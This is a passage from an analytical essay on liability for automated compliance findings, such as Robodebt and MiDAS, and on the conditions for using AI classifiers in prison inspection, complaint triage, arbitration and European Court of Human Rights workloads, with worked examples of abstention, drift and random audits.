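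More people faced consequences in Australia. The Australian Public Service Commission announced in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. They included two former heads of the responsible department, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, whom the commission could not punish because they had left the public service. It recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who were still public servants, one of whom retired before being penalised.

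In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission also published its findings on six people. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for the Cabinet, and that another misled the ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

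These officials had to answer for concealing legal doubts, failing to ask for advice or failing to pass warnings on, not for any particular wrong debt. The code of conduct requires care and diligence, so ignorance was a much weaker defence than it would be under *Farmer*. The commissioner wrote that "simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it".

A missed breach in a prison would probably take longer to discover than the Robodebt or MiDAS failures, because people in those cases received bills showing that something had happened and how much it had cost them, while the asthmatic man received a letter saying nothing was wrong.

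### The developer

In Michigan, Fast Enterprises had built the MiDAS system and another contractor had managed the project. Both argued that the agency, not they, had made the fraud findings. The district judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, since a jury could find that they had contributed and that the harm was foreseeable. Fast Enterprises also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue. The judge repeated the appeals court's reply that "MiDAS did not create itself". The company also could not rely on having followed the agency's instructions in good faith, because the law already required proper notice of an accusation and the company's contract had promised that the system would comply with the law. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the claimants dropped the case after a settlement, so no jury decided whether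 the contractors were liable.

European governments have accepted in principle that someone should answer for a wrong finding. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX* (2024), on AI in prisons and probation, calls for civil or criminal liability when such tools cause harm, even unintentionally, and for audits of private companies' products. It doesn't specify who should be liable, and recommendations of this kind don't bind states.

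The EU's new Product Liability Directive binds member states and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. The developer remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else, such as the deputy governor, contributed to the harm.

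The asthmatic man might have a claim, because the directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Muršić would have had no claim for his 27 days in an overcrowded cell unless they had made him ill. Degrading treatment and unlawful detention are not on the directive's list of compensable damage, and according to its preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

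Even if the man had a brain injury, he would face two difficulties. First, the classifier's manual states that it misses 30% of breaches, so a single miss would not necessarily show that it was defective. Second, the developer could argue that the finding was only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive still excludes information from its definition of a product. The man's lawyers would answer that the software itself malfunctioned, but no court has yet ruled on that argument under the new directive.

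### Must a human decide?

The Red Cross wants humans to make legal determinations because the law binds humans, not machines. Hackett and Comninos acknowledge the argument that AI could be more consistent and impartial than people, but reply that a system trained on biased data can repeat and amplify the bias.

A state can be bound by a duty and answer for every breach of it without a human performing each step, so their conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. States already act through automated systems, for example when a speed camera and a computer produce a fine. Since 2017, Germany's law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions if another law authorises them and they involve neither discretion nor room for judgement. Under a test like that, a program could find that a cell was smaller than a strict legal minimum, but not that the cell was degrading.

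Requiring a human mind behind each decision can even help the state. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to excuse him from paying interest. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision to excuse him, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third thought the law had to adapt to automation. On the majority's reasoning, a prison service could disown a finding of breach issued by its own classifier.

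In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered four grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and harmful side effects on others. He concluded that none of them justifies such a right and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that among 100 complaints scored 0.08, about eight describe real breaches.

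Huq has a point, since a human check does not guarantee a correct decision. Michigan's investigators left errors in place. But calibration is little help to those eight prisoners, who all receive the same letter as the other 92. Calibration is also hard to test for a standard such as "degrading treatment", because someone must first decide which complaints describe real breaches. And Huq was mainly concerned with government decisions about individuals, whereas a compliance finding judges the government itself, so there is more reason to want a decision-maker the government does not control.

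Hackett and Comninos make a better argument when they warn that no algorithm should filter out a plea for medical help as "background noise". State liability compensates the asthmatic man after his injury, but a person who read his letter in the autumn could have moved him. This is a reason to make sure someone reads such letters, but not to reject a machine's finding that the man is in danger.

A perfectly accurate classifier would leave no errors to answer for, but accuracy alone would not give its findings legal force. Michigan law required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims, and the district judge considered it clear that MiDAS was not such a representative, which would have been just as true if it had never made a mistake. Some Robodebt victims owed at least as much as the government had taken from them, but they can still receive compensation if they show that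 the unlawful demand caused them loss.

A legislature could change this by authorising the classifier, and perfect accuracy would be a strong reason to do so for rules that set fixed limits. For a standard such as "degrading" treatment, "perfect" has to mean either that the classifier always agrees with the court or that it is right even when the court is wrong. In the first case, the court has to keep deciding cases so that there are rulings to compare the classifier with. In the second, people would have to settle what "degrading" requires before they could tell whether the classifier was right.

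## Which tasks can be given to a classifier, and on what conditions?

An inspectorate can use a classifier without letting it decide anything. The software could search files or suggest which prison to visit, while people make every finding. The table lists five possible tasks, from least to most authority:

| Task | What follows from the output | What a missed breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records | A person reads the documents found | A relevant document stays unread |
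| Sorting complaints | Staff read some complaints sooner | A justified complaint waits |
| Triggering an inspection | Inspectors visit a facility | A bad facility gets no extra visit |
| Drafting a finding | An official accepts, changes or rejects the draft | An official signs a finding of compliance |
| Issuing a finding | The finding takes legal effect | The complaint ends there |

A classifier can have more influence over findings than its assigned task suggests. If an office uses one to search a million pages and staff read only the results, they will make their findings without any document the search misses.

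### Searching records

*Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (Nemkova, Ubani and Albert, 2025) tested language models on 1,000 Telegram posts, mostly in Russian and about the war in Ukraine. The models had to classify each post by whether it mentioned a human-rights violation, and 517 posts did. Two native speakers labelled every post, and a third person with expertise settled the 184 they disagreed on.

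GPT-4 did best, but its mistakes depended on the prompt. These are approximate numbers of posts for two English prompts, calculated from the published rates:

| Prompt | Violations found | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 476 | 41 | 134 |
| Instructions and labelled examples | 408 | 109 | 66 |

Both prompts led to about 175 mistakes, so accuracy was 82% either way. For a search, the first prompt is clearly better, because reading a false alarm takes someone a minute, while a missed post may never turn up again. The second might suit an organisation that wanted to publish a count of violations without checking each one.

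A high detection rate can also be worthless. A small version of Meta's LLaMA-3 found 99% of the violations when given examples and instructions in Russian, but it flagged about 98% of all posts.

These models are old, and current ones probably do better. But about half the posts in the sample mentioned a violation. The share would be much lower in a prison's daily logs, so staff would have to read more false alarms for each violation they found.

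### Sorting complaints

Even if a person still decides each complaint, sorting can determine whose complaint anyone examines properly. In 2025 the European Court decided 38,573 applications, but only around 7,000 of them by a judgment, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026). It struck out the rest or declared them inadmissible. Some of those will have ended in settlements, and many were probably hopeless. But the Court found at least one violation in 816 of its 914 judgments. Applicants who reach a judgment therefore usually win, and most of those who lose do so at the earlier stages, which sorting would affect.

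Translation software can also affect how a classifier scores a complaint. In a talk printed in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), Veronika Fikfak warned that translation tools often dull the emotional language of human-rights complaints. A classifier might therefore rate a desperate letter in Georgian as routine if it scores the English translation.

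Defenders of triage can reply that any office with more complaints than its staff can handle at once already has a queue, and that the order of that queue harms someone. If staff take complaints in the order they arrive, a man with untreated asthma may wait behind 300 complaints about lost parcels. Since 2009, the European Court has had a policy of taking urgent cases first. The classifier's order should therefore be compared with the existing one, and it may well be better.

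That is a good reply if the classifier only changes the order, but it doesn't justify letting software replace the first reading. If a prison complaint takes ten minutes to read, 1,000 complaints take about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. That is little compared with the time needed to investigate them. A staff member could read every complaint on arrival and mark the urgent ones, and the classifier could then move up others the reader missed.

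Moving one complaint up the queue delays another, so the office should reserve some hearings for the oldest complaints and compare waiting times by language, prison and type of prisoner. If complaints in Burmese take twice as long to reach a hearing as complaints in English, the office needs to know why, even if the classifier's overall accuracy is high.

### Abstention

Developers often suggest that a classifier should handle only the cases where its confidence is high and abstain from the rest. For example, the asthmatic man's score of 0.08 gives an answer of "no breach" with a confidence of 1 − 0.08, or 0.92. If the office requires a confidence of at least 0.95, the classifier abstains and a person decides the complaint.

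Coverage is the share of cases the classifier still decides. Researchers call the error rate on those cases the risk. Here are invented results for 1,000 complaints:

| Confidence required | Decided by the classifier | Coverage | Errors | Error rate on cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 70% | 42 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 40% | 8 | 2% |

A higher threshold reduces errors but leaves more work for people. This works only if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An error rate of 2% also doesn't show which kinds of errors remain, and all eight of them might be missed breaches.

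In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested abstention on European Court cases. They trained neural networks on cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested them on about 1,000 cases from 2017 to 2019. In the hardest version of the task, a network predicted from the facts, for each of 14 articles, whether the Court had found a violation. One of their measures is the share of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the wrong answer had the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would give 50%, and perfect ones would give 0%.

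With ordinary training, the networks' own probabilities ranked the wrong answer first in about 12% to 19% of pairs, depending on the network. A slower method reduced this to 8% to 10%. It runs the network ten times on the same case, with different parts randomly switched off each time, and treats disagreement between the runs as doubt.

Santosh and colleagues conclude that larger networks tend to be overconfident, but on this task that depends on how one measures confidence. The large version of one network did worse than the small version when confidence was measured by the network's own probabilities (19% against 13%), but slightly better when it was measured by the repeated runs (8% against 9%).

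So abstention can remove many errors, at least on cases like those in the training data. It is hard to say how many, because the published scores average over all possible thresholds. An inspectorate could not use them to work out how many cases it would have to give to people to get the error rate down to 2%. The averages also include five articles that the Court found violated in fewer than 1% of the training cases, for which a prediction of "no violation" is nearly always right.

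All the test cases came from the same court as the training cases, in the same format. Unfamiliar cases are a harder test, because a classifier can be confident about kinds of cases that were not in its training data. Suppose a word-counting classifier has learned from men's prisons that the word "nurse" is associated with lawful treatment, and each mention subtracts 0.5 from a complaint's total. A woman writes that guards kept her handcuffed to a bed while she gave birth. She mentions the nurse eight times. The word "birth" never occurred in training, so it adds nothing, and the other familiar words roughly cancel out. The total is −4, which converts to a score of 0.02, so the classifier is 98% confident that there was no breach and does not abstain.

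A developer can add a separate check that sends a person any text unlike the training texts. That would probably catch her complaint, but not a change in the law, such as the new minimum of 4 square metres.

### Starting an inspection but never cancelling one

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 facilities are in breach. A classifier detects 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 10% of the other facilities. Then conditions drift away from the training data, and it detects only 60%:

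| | Before the drift | After the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 125 |
| Real breaches among them | 45 | 30 |
| Clear | 860 | 875 |
| Breaches among them | 5 | 20 |

Only about a third of the original flags are right, so nobody should treat a flag as a finding. The drift lowers the share of clear results that are right only slightly, from more than 99% to nearly 98%, but it raises the number of bad facilities with a clear result from five to 20. The number of flags falls from 140 to 125, and a minister who looked only at that figure might wrongly conclude that the prisons had improved.

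In a one-way design, a flag can start an inspection, but a clear result never certifies compliance or cancels a visit. Suppose inspectors already visit every facility once every four years, or 250 a year. If a clear result cancelled those visits, the 20 bad facilities that the classifier wrongly cleared could go undiscovered for as long as it kept repeating the mistake. If the visits continue, inspectors will reach about five of the 20 each year and all of them within four years. That is a long time for prisoners to spend in degrading conditions, but no longer than they would have waited without the classifier.

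This protection depends on the budget. To visit every flagged facility and still see a quarter of the others each year, the inspectorate would need about 355 visits instead of 250. If it gets no extra money, it has to take visits from somewhere. Assume that inspectors notice every breach at the places they visit:

| Use of 250 visits | Breaches found before the drift | Breaches found after the drift | Yearly chance of a visit for a facility with a clear result |
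|---|---|---|---|
| All at random, no classifier | 12 or 13 | 12 or 13 | 25% |
| Flagged facilities first, the rest at random | 45 or 46 | About 33 | 13–14% |

Even after the drift, inspectors find more than twice as many breaches with the classifier as without it, which is a strong argument for using one. But a facility with a clear result now gets a visit only every seven or eight years. The inspectorate has cancelled about half of the ordinary visits to these facilities without deciding to. A one-way design therefore needs a fixed minimum number of ordinary visits that inspectors cannot reassign to flagged facilities.

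It also has to stop people from treating the absence of a flag as proof that a prison follows the rules. A deputy governor could tell a court that he had no reason to worry because his prison was not on the list. One remedy is to add some randomly chosen facilities to the list without telling governors or inspectors which ones they are. Neither being on the list nor being left off it then proves much. Inspectors also have to look for themselves, because they can't assume that the software flagged the facility they are visiting.

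### The AI Arbitrator

Commercial arbitration, in which companies pay a private arbitrator to settle a dispute, is a test case for the next level of authority. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, despite its name, only writes drafts. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can settle from documents alone. According to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, its developers trained it on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases.

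The parties submit their claims and evidence, and correct the software's summaries of them. A human arbitrator then edits the software's account of the main issues and comments on its analysis of each. The software drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The advertised savings, 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost, therefore seem to come from tests.

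The comparison with detention is weak. Two building firms can refuse the software, and both hold copies of the contract and the invoices, whereas a prisoner may be unable to refuse it, and the prison writes most of the documents. Showing people a summary of their own complaint is still worth copying. If the complaints office had done this, the asthmatic man could have pointed out that the summary omitted the date of the ventilation check.

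Hiding the draft is a worse idea for prisons, because the prisoner can't tell whether the official changed it. Fikfak and Helfer propose in Verfassungsblog that a human-rights court tell the parties whether it accepted, modified or rejected an automated recommendation.

A human signature does not prove that a human made the decision. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in a dispute involving the health agency Santé Québec. The arbitrator had used an AI tool that invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, but found that this one had "delegated part of his decision-making power".

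Anyone can expose invented citations by looking them up. But if the software had cited real cases and weighed them badly, the court would have seen no obvious sign in the award that the arbitrator had delegated the reasoning to software. An office that uses drafts could ask its officials to record a provisional answer before they open the draft. It could then count how often they changed their answer after reading it, and check whether they usually moved towards "no breach".

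### Repetitive cases at the European Court

If a machine could issue any findings at the European Court of Human Rights, the obvious cases to give it would be the repetitive ones that go to committees of three judges. At the end of October 2026, committees had 46,600 of the 59,800 applications pending before judges, or 78%, according to the Court's *Statistics* (2026).

Some of these cases seem almost as routine as data entry. In *Gavrilă and Others v. Romania* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with 15 applications in one judgment. In a January 2024 judgment on prison conditions, it set out the details in a table, with columns for the prison, dates, square metres per inmate, number of toilets and sum awarded.

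In her talk, Fikfak said that the Court already uses software to group similar cases, decision trees to guide staff through admissibility and repetitive issues, and spreadsheets to calculate damages. She regards most of this as uncontroversial. But she would not let AI decide whether a complaint is "manifestly ill-founded", because that question leaves too much to the judge's discretion.

She is also wary of a planned chatbot that would answer questions about the Court's case law for its judges and lawyers. She said that comparable commercial tools invent material 17% to 33% of the time. Newer models may do better, but she is also concerned about a problem they could still have, which is stating the outcome of an earlier case correctly but leaving out the facts that explain it. A lawyer who relied on such an answer might then apply the precedent to a case where those facts are different.

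The committees' boundary has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide that a case is repetitive before a program can treat it as one. Fifteen prisoners may have had the same floor space, but if one of them uses a wheelchair, his case may need a different analysis. That fact would appear in the "specific grievances" column of the table in the January 2024 judgment, if the person filling in the table noticed it.

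Committees have a safeguard against this because they can rule only unanimously. If one judge disagrees, the case can go to a Chamber of seven judges, which is a kind of abstention. A developer could imitate this by requiring three models to agree, but models trained on the same judgments would often overlook the same thing. Any such mistake would also be permanent, because a committee's judgment is final.

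In these cases, software could still fill in the table, calculate the space per person and draft the judgment, so the judges could spend their time checking whether each applicant belongs in the group.

### Trials, audits and expiry dates

The safest way to start is the shadow test that Hackett and Comninos suggest, because its output has no effect and so puts no detainee's rights at risk. They do not think military exercises are enough, since no exercise can cover every situation in a real war. After a shadow test, a state can adjust the tool, adopt it or discard it.

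Such a test has to be large. If inspectors visit 250 of the 1,000 facilities at random, they will find about 12 breaches. If the classifier flagged 11 of those 12 facilities, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 98%. A shadow test also cannot show how inspectors will behave once they see the output. To learn that, Fikfak recommends experiments with the people who will use the tool, before a court adopts it.

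She also wants the European Court to publish an assessment of a tool's effects on human rights. According to a Council of Europe survey published in 2026, EU law will require a similar assessment for high-risk systems once its postponed rules apply.

For prisons, the most relevant standard is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024). This non-binding text sets several conditions that would suit a compliance classifier:

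- Authorities should use AI only if it is strictly necessary, and remain fully responsible for it.
- AI should assist prison staff and not replace them.
- People whose rights are affected by a decision based on AI should have access to human review and an effective way to complain.
- Independent evaluators should examine the tools at regular intervals, and the initial budget should take the cost into account.

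In a draft explanatory report, the Council of Europe says the right to human review applies whether AI replaces a human decision or only assists one. So an official could not avoid review by saying the score was just one factor.

The recommendation was written mainly for tools that assess or manage prisoners. It says, for example, that professionals, not software, should take decisions that follow from a risk assessment. It also encourages automatic alerts "in cases of non-compliance", apparently by offenders, if the alerts improve monitoring, with professionals keeping the final responsibility. The one-way design would use alerts in the same way for non-compliance by the prison.

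"Regular intervals" doesn't specify how an evaluator would notice that a classifier had got worse. The inspectorate can detect this by randomly visiting facilities where the classifier found no breaches, if it decides in advance how many breaches should trigger an investigation of the classifier. Suppose it makes 100 such visits a year and investigates whenever they reveal two or more breaches. It would have about a 69% chance of noticing the drift in the example within the first year. If there had been no drift, it would still investigate needlessly about 11% of the time. The inspectorate can use its ordinary visits for this at no extra cost if it chooses them at random.

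Expiry dates, which the recommendation does not mention, would make the evaluations harder to ignore. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, continued for years despite early legal warnings. If permission to use a classifier lapsed after 12 months, or as soon as a court changed the relevant law, someone would have to argue for renewing it, using a new shadow test and the results of the random visits as evidence. An independent body, not the prison service, should decide whether to renew it.

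An inspectorate has to keep enough staff to do the work without the classifier. If it has dismissed most of its inspectors, then when the permission to use the classifier expires, it will renew it whatever the test results.
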